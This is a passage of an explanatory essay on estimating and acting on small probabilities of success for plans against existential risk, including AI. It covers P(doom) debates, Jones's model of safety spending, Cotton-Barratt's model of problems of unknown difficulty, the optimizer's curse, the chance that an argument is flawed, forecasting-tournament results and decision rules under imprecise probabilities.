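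So the value of an early step depends on how much further work will follow. If none will, the step is worth only the tenth of a percentage point it adds to the chance of success. Yudkowsky's later "Death with Dignity" post urged people to fight for gains in log-odds, which can be good advice for choosing steps in a long campaign.

### Several hurdles

Many plans fail if any one of several steps fails. Suppose a technical safeguard has a 20% chance of working, and governments have an 80% chance of adopting it if it works. The plan then has a 16% chance of success (0.2 × 0.8). Raising the safeguard's chance of working by ten percentage points would bring this to 24% (0.3 × 0.8), while raising the chance of adoption by ten points would bring it only to 18% (0.2 × 0.9). A gain at one step is multiplied by the probability of passing the other, so effort is better spent on the less likely step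 if a point is equally hard to gain at both.

Equal gains on the two hurdles may not take equal effort. If effort moves each hurdle along its own logistic curve, doubling the odds of the technical part, which has a 20% chance of success, raises the plan's chance from 16% to 27%. Doubling the odds of adoption, which has an 80% chance, raises it only to 18%, so the weaker hurdle is again the better one to work on. But diplomats can't do the chemistry, and if the people available can improve only the chance of adoption, two points may be the most they can add to the plan's chance.

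If a plan has almost no chance of clearing one hurdle, improving its odds on the others achieves little. If the safeguard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, making its adoption certain raises the plan's chance of success only from 0.08% to 0.1%. A plan can also be likely to fail when every hurdle looks easy. With ten hurdles, each with a 90% chance of being cleared, it fails about two times in three.

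The 80% is the chance of adoption if the safeguard works, and it could be much lower for a safeguard that only seems to work. Multiplying chances that people estimated separately, as though the hurdles were unrelated, may give an answer that is far too low, because a competent team that passes one hurdle is more likely to pass the next.

### Does a precise probability of doom matter?

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for their "P(doom)", roughly the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that the exact number hardly matters once it exceeds 1%. It says the other existential risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, are probably below 1%, so AI comes first whether its risk is 1% or 99%. It adds that the list of useful projects wouldn't change much either, because people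 should try as many of them as possible, and quickly.

One reader, who works on setting priorities, strongly disagreed. He said he would take robust and widely credible estimates over billions of dollars for reducing the risk. Such estimates would help set budgets across causes, and they could determine whether an action is good or bad. His example was racing to build advanced AI, which may stop a worse developer from getting there first but raises the chance of an accident.

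Whether hurrying is wise can depend on how likely an accident already is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that hurrying removes a 5% chance of a catastrophe caused by a reckless rival, but multiplies the chance of a catastrophic accident by 1.5. If the accident risk was 1%, hurrying adds half a percentage point of risk and removes five. If it was 5%, hurrying adds two and a half points, so it still reduces the total risk. If it was 20%, hurrying adds ten points and is a serious mistake. The added and removed risks are equal when the accident risk starts at 10%.

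The question in the post is whether there are any projects that one would clearly reject at a low risk and accept at a high one. Harmless research is worth doing at either level, as assumed in the post. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI may be an example, because it would mean giving up whatever good the technology could do. A person might reasonably refuse to give that up to avoid a 1% risk but gladly do so to avoid a 90% one.

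Another reader pointed out that the largest risk isn't always the best one to work on, because it also matters how much one can reduce it. If a billion dollars would cut a 20% risk by a hundredth of a percentage point and a 0.5% risk by a tenth of a point, the money should go to the smaller risk. This reader thought that precision beyond the nearest factor of ten probably doesn't matter, and the post's defender accepted that as a better statement of the claim. This is a large concession, because people disagree even about the nearest factor of ten, and the answer depends on whether they mean the next ten years or the next eighty, and on whether they count a collapse of civilisation as existential.

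In the same discussion, a contributor defended the post by saying that lowering the risk from 99% to 90%, or from 10% to 1%, would increase the expected value of the future tenfold. This is true only of the first change, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The second raises it from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth. Both changes add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are equally valuable if a surviving future has the same value in both cases.

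They also multiply the odds of survival by the same factor, eleven, so on a logistic curve they would take the same effort. The contributor was therefore right that it makes little difference which of these two risks one starts from. But the same effort from a starting risk of 50% would raise the chance of survival to about 92%, a gain of 42 points, so on that curve it matters a good deal whether the risk is near the middle or near either end.

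*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* collects Yudkowsky's other reasons for disliking P(doom). He argues that people who give the same number may picture the problem completely differently, and that few of them have practised turning beliefs into calibrated probabilities. He thinks the number now works like an astrological sign. His main practical complaint is that it isn't conditional on what anyone does. A comment on *stop talking about p doom* adds that this encourages fatalism by making the risk seem fixed.

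The complaint is correct, because an unconditional number hides how much a given action would change the risk. Suppose two people both give a P(doom) of 20%. One thinks the risk is 10% with an international treaty and 30% without, and that a treaty is as likely as not. The other thinks the risk is 20% either way. The first person believes a treaty would lower the risk by twenty percentage points, while the second believes it would make no difference.

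Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction. Several readers found this no clearer, because any policy leaves some risk, and he doesn't specify whether "prevent" means a remaining risk of 10%, 1% or zero. One of them, who works on preventing AI takeover, said the numbers worth discussing are the chances of a bad outcome given particular facts about how AI systems behave and a particular strategy for dealing with them. Those estimates are harder to produce than a single P(doom), but they are needed to work out a plan's marginal effect.

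*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* considers several levels of precision we might need, from knowing only whether the odds exceed some cut-off to knowing them to the nearest factor of ten. It cites Carlsmith, who raised his own estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, and notes that it's unclear whether this changed any of his recommendations. The increase probably shouldn't have changed any recommendation about whether to take the risk seriously, but a government deciding how much to spend would need to know the odds more precisely.

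### How much to spend on a 1% risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the question as an ordinary problem in economics. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person (about $85,000). How much of that sum one should spend depends on how much spending lowers the risk.

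In his model, a typical American divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of the decade a single catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If $x$ is the amount spent on safety, the risk is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money could remove, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly spending removes that share. People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones shows that at this point the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk for each 1% increase in spending, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the product is 1.8%. A given percentage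 error in the effectiveness of spending therefore changes the ratio as much as the same percentage error in the risk.

For his main results he assumes a risk of 1%, half of it removable, and supposes that spending an entire year's national output would eliminate half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output (GDP) every year for the decade, and it leaves a risk of 0.67%. He counts only the remaining lives of people now living. Changing one input at a time gives the following:

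| Changed input | Low value | Best spending | High value | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that is removable (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Removable risk eliminated by one year's output (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the catastrophe (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

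The best level of spending is lower when spending is ineffective, because it buys little, and when it is very effective, because less is enough. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level to 29.5%.

Jones doesn't know the true values, so he also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs. When the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of runs but zero in a third of all runs, those where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to about 13%.

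His 1% is low by the standards of the field. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Solving his equation for higher risks than he tabulates shows what a jump to 5% or 20% would do, and how much the answer depends on whether the money works:

| Risk without spending | Best spending if a year's output eliminates 50% of the removable risk | Best spending if it eliminates only 10% |
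|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0% |
| 2% | 23% | 8% |
| 5% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 46% | 61% |

The pattern in these results is more informative than a figure like 61% of national output, which nobody should take literally. When safety spending works fairly well, a risk twenty times as large justifies only about three times the spending, because each extra dollar removes less risk and costs more in lost consumption. If it works badly, however, the justified amount rises from nothing at a 1% risk to a third of the economy at 5%.

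The weak point in Jones's analysis is his assumption about how well safety spending works. Nobody has measured how much existential risk a dollar removes, so he assumes that spending a year's output would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the risk, with every value equally likely. A more pessimistic assumption would produce many more cases in which the best amount to spend is zero. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number but that it was far more than anyone spends now. One percent of American output would be over $310 billion a year. His results support spending far more if safety spending works at least moderately well, but they can't show that it does.

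Jones's formula also assumes that the first dollar always does the most good. For a small risk this matches the logistic curve, which is already flattening out when the chance of survival is 99%. But if the chance of catastrophe is 99%, and all of it can be removed, a small step along the logistic curve removes only about a hundredth as much risk as the same step along Jones's. So his case for spending heavily on a 1% risk doesn't apply to people who think disaster is nearly certain, unless they also believe that the first efforts are the most productive.

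### When a few points change the decision

Whether the odds are 1%, 5% or 20% affects the decision only if the threshold for acting lies between those figures. If the threshold is 0.5%, all three estimates are high enough to justify acting. If it is 29%, as the previous section found for a plan that might destroy a fairly safe world, all three are too low. If it is 10%, only the 20% estimate is high enough, so the people concerned need to settle their disagreement about the odds.

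A difference of a point or two can also decide between plans that compete for the same money. If two plans cost the same and would achieve the same thing, a 5% chance is better than a 4% chance, though both may be far above the threshold for acting at all. Deciding where to add effort means comparing what the extra effort would achieve, so the next dollar can be better spent on a plan at 4% whose odds improve quickly with more effort than on a plan at 20% that has stalled. Where people can choose how much to spend, as in Jones's model, any change in the odds shifts the best amount a little, and that amount changes suddenly only near the point where spending becomes worthwhile.

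The cost of getting the decision wrong depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. If $t$ is the threshold, the expected value of acting from the previous section can be rewritten as

$$EV = (p - t)(G + L)$$

In the previous section's example, where the threshold was 10% and $G+L$ was 100, acting at 8% and refusing to act at 12% are each worse than the right choice by 2 on average. Refusing at 20% is worse by 10. A wrong decision therefore loses a smaller share of what is at stake when the odds are close to the threshold. But when the whole future of humanity is at stake, even 2% of it is an enormous loss, so correcting an estimate that is off by a few points can be worth a lot of work.

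## How can one estimate the odds of something never done before, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

Surgeons who operate on a burst aneurysm can count how many earlier patients survived. People working on an unsolved problem have no such record. They may know only that it is hard and that a certain amount of work hasn't solved it yet. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a simple model that turns that knowledge into a rough probability.

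### A problem of unknown difficulty

The model applies to problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a conjecture, building an economical fusion reactor or winning a change in the law. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but anyone can estimate the cost by multiplying the price of one laptop by the number of children. That method fails for a proof, because a single step may contain nearly all the difficulty.

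Each problem has a difficulty $D$, the amount of effort needed to solve it, and any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows $D$ even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 hours, seems more than 30% likely to contain $D$.

Someone who knows this little has no reason to think 1,000 to 10,000 hours more likely than 10,000 to 100,000, so the model gives every tenfold range the same probability, which spreads the difficulty evenly on a logarithmic scale. Spreading it evenly over the hours themselves would express a strong opinion. If the problem could take up to a billion hours, that would imply a 90% chance that it takes more than 100 million. A person's real beliefs would probably form a hump on the logarithmic scale, but a wide, smooth hump is nearly flat over short distances. In Cotton-Barratt's example,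 the flat line is never wrong by much more than a factor of two across the central range.

The line needs a floor $x$ and a ceiling $y$, since probabilities that stayed level forever could not add up to 100%. The chance of solving the problem by the time people have spent $z$ hours on it is then

$$P(\text{solved by } z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

If they have spent $z$ hours and failed, the difficulty must be greater than $z$. Everything below that point drops out, and the remaining probabilities rise in proportion. The chance that doubling the total effort will now succeed is

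$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(y/z)}$$

Suppose that 10<sup>5</sup> hours of work have failed and the difficulty may reach 10<sup>9</sup>. Doubling the effort succeeds with probability $\ln 2 / \ln 10^4$, or about 7.5%. The floor no longer matters, and the ceiling matters surprisingly little:

| Highest plausible difficulty (hours) | Chance that doubling the effort succeeds | Chance that a tenfold effort succeeds |
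|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>7</sup> | 15% | 50% |
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 7.5% | 25% |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 4.3% | 14% |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.0% | 10% |

If one person puts the ceiling at 10<sup>9</sup> and another puts it a thousand times higher, at 10<sup>12</sup>, their estimates of the value of doubling the effort still differ by less than a factor of two. If the ceiling is 10<sup>9</sup>, one extra hour has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem.

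All this assumes that a solution exists. A reader commenting on the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked how long he should expect to practise before a spell from *Harry Potter* worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that one should multiply the model's result by the probability that the task is possible at all. Failure also lowers that probability. Suppose someone began with even odds that a problem was solvable, and thought that any solution would take between one hour and 10<sup>9</sup> hours, with each tenfold range equally likely. The first 10<sup>5</sup> hours cover five of the nine ranges, so failing through all of them lowers the chance that the problem is solvable from 50% to 31%. Doubling the effort then has a 2.3% chance of success, compared with 7.5% if a solution were certain to exist.

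This correction also removes an odd feature of the model. With a fixed ceiling, every failure makes the next doubling look more promising, because fewer possibilities remain. After 10<sup>7</sup> hours of failure, the next doubling would have a 15% chance of success. Once the person allows that the task may be impossible, the chance is 2.7%, hardly different from before. Cotton-Barratt also describes an alternative without a ceiling, the Pareto distribution, in which each doubling is equally likely to work however many have already failed.

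The even spread represents complete ignorance, but people usually know something about the problem and should use it. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gave the example of the COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on it when the disease appeared, but it was obvious that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not vaccinate billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might.

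### Can one problem be a thousand times less tractable than another?

A problem's tractability is the share of it that people can expect to solve by doubling the effort spent on it, or, if the problem can't be partly solved, the chance that doubling the effort solves it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* takes a 10% chance as typical. One doubling would be certain to solve a problem ten times more tractable than that, but such easy problems are rare among large, neglected ones. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort, for a 10% chance. The essay argues that with a thousand times the effort, humanity would do far better than that even on the Riemann hypothesis or a Mars colony. So the tractability of most problems worth considering should be within a factor of ten of the typical value.

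Cotton-Barratt's formula supports this. For a doubling of effort to have less than a 1% chance of success, the ceiling would have to be more than 2<sup>100</sup> times the effort so far, a 31-digit number. So anyone who gives such a low figure needs some reason beyond uncertainty about how hard the problem is.

A good reason of this kind may be that the problem is impossible, that the next doubling falls well short of a known minimum cost, as with the vaccine, or that nobody has any idea where to start. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. One reader of the essay noted that Rob Bensinger of MIRI had similarly described the institute as seeing no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. Anyone who shares that view can't use the hundredfold range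 to show that AI safety research has at least a 1% chance of success per doubling. Another commenter imagined a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematical problem, has tried every method he knows and can't learn new ones. His chance of solving it in the next hundred hours may well be less than 1%. A whole research field can invent new methods, so it is usually in a better position than the student.

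Some evidence suggests that effort works this way. The essay points out that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew roughly exponentially, as one would expect if each doubling of effort had about the same chance of success. In a further post, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this in any field with many problems of widely varying difficulty. If each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, each range takes about ten times as much work as the one before and yields about the same benefit. But conjectures are a favourable case, because mathematicians choose to write down questions that seem worth attacking.

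### Why a best guess of the difficulty misleads

Suppose that other people will put 100,000 hours into a problem before it is too late, and a new group could add 100,000 more. The group's best guess is that the problem takes 150,000 hours to solve. If that guess were exactly right, the problem would be solved in time only with the group's help. But if the difficulty could be anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million hours, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the group's work raises the chance of success only from 50% to 57.5%.

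The same mistake can also discourage people. If the best guess were a million hours, the group's contribution would look useless, because 200,000 hours would not be enough. With a range of 10,000 to 100 million hours, it would still raise the chance of success from 25% to 32.5%. When the range of possible difficulties is wide, any one group is unlikely to tip the result, but its work is rarely certain to be wasted.

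In an example about fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on research, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of finding one before spending reaches a hundred times the total so far. These guesses make each extra dollar of research worth about $22, a figure he offers only as a reason to do a more careful calculation. Much of that value comes from getting fusion sooner. When the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, a solution that comes too late is worth nothing, so the value of research depends on how much work people can do in time.

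### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

A foundation is comparing ten plans, each with a 5% chance of success. Its estimates of those chances are right on average but typically off by two percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8% on average. If the threshold for acting is 7%, the foundation will find at least one plan that seems to clear it about four times out of five, even though none of them does.

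*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which occurs even when each individual estimate is unbiased. If the plans are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest estimate is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three plans and 1.54 for ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. The chosen plan is therefore overrated by at least as much as the truly best plan, whose error averages zero.

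If the plans differ in quality, the evaluator often picks the best one because it is better, and the overrating shrinks. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the evaluator picks the right one 73% of the time and overrates the choice by 0.54 standard deviations. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the originally printed figure of 0.22 to an error in the simulation. The effect is also smaller when the estimates share their errors. If all ten plans depend on the same technology and the foundation has misjudged it, all ten estimates will be wrong in the same direction, so the mistake won't favor any one plan.

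The usual remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and pull it back towards what is normal for plans of that kind. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recalls that its author's own paper of 2007 had a lot in common with Smith and Winkler's and used the same kind of method. Suppose that such plans typically have a 5% chance of success, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and that the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of six. The right weight for a new estimate is

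$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+6^2} = 0.2$$

A plan that seems to have a 20% chance is therefore adjusted to 8%, which is 5% plus a fifth of the 15-point difference. A rival plan has a more careful estimate of 14%, whose error has a standard deviation of only three points. That estimate gets a weight of 0.5, so it is adjusted to 9.5%. The correction can change which plan looks best. But it depends on knowing what is normal for such plans, and Ben-Haim objects that people often have no good source for those numbers.

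### Optimism about one's own projects

The people who work on a plan tend to be those who thought most highly of it. Even if nobody is prone to wishful thinking, this selects people whose estimates happened to be too high, for the same reason that the foundation's favourite looks too good. Wishful thinking adds to the problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that people who build a model with a desired outcome in mind tend to reach that outcome, and that this has happened to some great scientists. The danger is greatest when there are several models of the same thing, all known to be incomplete, as is normal for a plan that nobody has tried.

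Vague language makes this kind of optimism harder to detect. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the written report described the plan to President Kennedy only as having "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

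Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the experts into two teams that repeatedly criticise each other. One team tries to assess the risk objectively, while the other plays devil's advocate and tries to show the danger. For a plan's odds of success, the second team would look for ways the plan could fail. This would work better than subtracting a fixed amount for optimism, because insiders can also be too pessimistic, especially about a problem they have worked on for years without success.

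### What if the argument behind the number is wrong?

An expert who calculates a plan's chance of success gives the probability of success if the calculation is sound. As Ord and colleagues point out, a decider needs the probability overall, which also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed. Writing $S$ for success and $A$ for a sound argument,

$$P(S) = P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

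Suppose the expert puts the chance of success at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and the plan would have a 10% chance of success if the argument is flawed. The first term is about 0.0001% and the second is 0.1%. The overall chance is about 0.1%, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The previous section used the same reasoning on Coral's million-to-one odds against Mr. Topaz.

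The correction matters mainly when the estimate is close to 0% or 100%. If the expert's figure were 10%, a 1% chance of a flaw could move it only to between 9.9% and 10.9%. For a plan with a claimed 99.9% chance of success, the correction lowers the estimate instead. A 5% chance of a flaw in the estimate, with even odds of success if it is flawed, would raise the chance of failure from 0.1% to 2.6%.

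Flaws are common. Ord and colleagues cite research on a large database of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so this is a lower limit on the share of papers with serious errors. A study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right.

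A mistake in an estimate can lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that left out radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered.

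Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after the collider had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be here to observe anything if the Earth had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, which supported the original conclusion despite the flaw in the argument.

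Ord and colleagues accept that some small probabilities are meaningful, such as the odds of winning a lottery. Their formula also gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil for fear of some unknown danger, because not dropping it might be just as dangerous. They also allow for the possibility that their own method is wrong. In one example, they raise a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, the estimate should still be about one in ten million.

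The estimate is weak because nobody has good evidence for the probability of success if the argument is flawed. The example above used 10%. If it were 0.1% instead, the overall chance would be about one in 90,000, which is eleven times the expert's figure rather than a thousand times. People who find an error in a proof that perpetual motion is impossible shouldn't give the next perpetual motion machine a 10% chance of working, because they have other reasons to think it won't.

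Independent arguments reduce the problem. If a second argument also gives a chance of one in a million and has its own 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is only one in 10,000, and the overall estimate falls from 0.1% to about 0.001%. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva used this approach, arguing that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already have shown the damage. But a claim can still go far beyond what such arguments support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that safety case, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>.

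### How good are people at this?

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise probabilities are more informative than rough ones. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition funded by American intelligence agencies. The 380 questions concerned events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, so that a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Then they rounded the forecasts to a few broad categories and scored them again. The typical (median) increase in error was as follows:

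| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three ("low", "moderate", "high") | Two ("likely", "unlikely") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost the most accuracy from rounding because their original forecasts contained the most information. Rounding their forecasts to seven equal categories reduced accuracy by 10.2%, compared with 1.7% when the categories near 0% and 100% were narrower. With equal categories, a 1% forecast becomes 7%, which could easily push a plan past the threshold for acting on it.

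These results show that numerical forecasts of unique political events are not always falsely precise. But the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the researchers say they can't tell from their data how precision affects forecasts several years ahead. The questions also had to have clear answers during the study, and many plans for humanity's survival will never produce one.

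The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to extend its research on better forecasting to existential risks. Between June and October 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

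By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

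Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in clean technology. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. In clean technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50.

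The institute found correlations close to zero between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and how high or low they estimated long-term risks to be. So a good record on settled questions is, for now, little help in deciding whom to believe about existential risk, and it doesn't establish that the specialists are right about extinction. The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030.

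Very low probabilities are even harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 0.1% chance each, and none happens. If the true chance were 1% each, there would still be a 37% chance that none happened, so the record would be weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%. People also tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then overestimate them. The wording of the question may matter too. One reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* wondered whether AI experts who give a 2% chance of catastrophe might have said 1 in 50,000 if the question had asked for odds. Another suspected that showing people examples of very unlikely events would influence them more than asking for odds. The institute plans to work on better methods for low-probability forecasts.

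### Why an even split between 2% and 18% counts as 10%

After all these corrections, a group may still be torn between two estimates. Suppose it thinks a plan's chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, depending on some fact about the world that it can't discover in time. The overall chance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 18\% = 10\%$$

If the plan's chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, there is a 1% probability that the chance is 2% and the plan succeeds, and a 9% probability that the chance is 18% and the plan succeeds. The total is 10%, so in a single choice the plan has the same expected value as one with a firm 10% chance, provided success and failure are worth the same under both plans. With the gain of 90 and loss of 10 from the second section, the group expects to lose 8 if the chance is 2% and gain 8 if it is 18%. The average is zero,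 as it is for a firm 10%.

The two plans differ if the group can try twice. With a firm 10%, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 19%. With the uncertain plan it is 18.4%, because an unfavourable fact lowers the odds of both attempts. The spread would also matter if the group could learn the fact before choosing.

This averaging applies to probabilities and not to everything that determines them, such as a problem's difficulty.

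### When no single number seems justified

Averaging can produce strange results when people know almost nothing. Suppose a decision-maker has no idea how likely a plan is to work and spreads her belief evenly over every power of ten from 10<sup>−100</sup> to 1. The middle of that range is 10<sup>−50</sup>, but the average is 0.43%, nearly all of it from the top few powers. If she stops at 10<sup>−10</sup> instead, the average is 4.3%. If she spreads her belief evenly over the probabilities themselves, it is 50%. She could defend any of the three as an expression of complete ignorance, but if the plan is worth trying only when its chance of success is above 1%, she would reject it under the first and go ahead under the other two.

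A defender of single numbers would reply that these are three different opinions and that she should think harder about which one she holds. But some people deny that there is always a right answer. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) notes that many people doubt whether unique events can have probabilities at all, and cites John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. Keynes wrote of some such matters, "We simply do not know." A more moderate view is that the evidence may justify a range, say from 2% to 18%, without making any number inside it more reasonable than another. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. It differs from the even split above, which gave each end a 50% weight.

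Expected value then becomes a range too. With a gain of 90 and a loss of 10, acting is worth anything from −8 to +8, compared with zero for doing nothing. There are several rules for choosing in this situation:

- The cautious rule, called maximin expected utility, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Here that means doing nothing.
- A compromise rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values. With 40% of the weight on the lowest, acting scores +1.6 and the group should act.
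- A permissive rule rejects an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. It allows the group either to act or to do nothing.

The cautious rule sometimes favours action. If humanity's chance of survival is between 20% and 80% without a plan and between 25% and 60% with it, the rule favours the plan because its worst case is 25% rather than 20%. That choice is questionable because it ignores everything except the worst case. The compromise rule requires a weight that nobody knows how to choose, and the permissive rule provides no guidance in exactly the cases where people want it.

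The cautious rule can also lead someone to refuse a guaranteed profit. Suppose one ticket costs 10 and pays 100 if the plan succeeds, and another costs 85 and pays 100 if it fails. If the probability of success ranges from 2% to 18%, the lowest expected value is −8 for the first ticket and −3 for the second, so a person who considers them one at a time refuses both. Together they cost 95 and are certain to pay 100. Someone who used any single probability would buy at least one of them, because the first is worth buying above 10% and the second below 15%. A defender of the rule can answer that the person should consider the tickets together, but the second offer may arrive after she has refused the first.

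Ben-Haim recommends a rule that doesn't use probabilities, called robust-satisficing. The decider first sets the worst result she would accept, then chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error in its estimate and still meet that standard. In its simplest form,

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{estimated value} - \text{required value}}{\text{typical size of error}}$$

Suppose plan A has an estimated value of 15 with a typical error of 10, and plan B has an estimated value of 10 with a typical error of 2. If the decider needs at least 5, A's robustness is 1 and B's is 2.5, so she should choose B. If she needs at least 9, A is more robust, at 0.6 compared with 0.5 for B. A plan that must deliver its full estimated value to succeed has a robustness of zero, so any overestimate would make it fail.

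The rule suits someone with a clear minimum to meet, such as keeping enough people alive to rebuild. But they still have to judge how large the errors might be, which is hard for the same reason that estimating the probability was. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the assumed sizes, the most robust option is the one most likely to meet the minimum, so the rule leads to the same choice as a calculation with probabilities.

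As with the estimates of 1%, 5% and 20% in the previous section, the choice between these rules matters only when the threshold for acting lies inside the range. With a threshold of 1%, one would act under all three rules that compare expected values.

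## When is it worth paying to learn the odds first?

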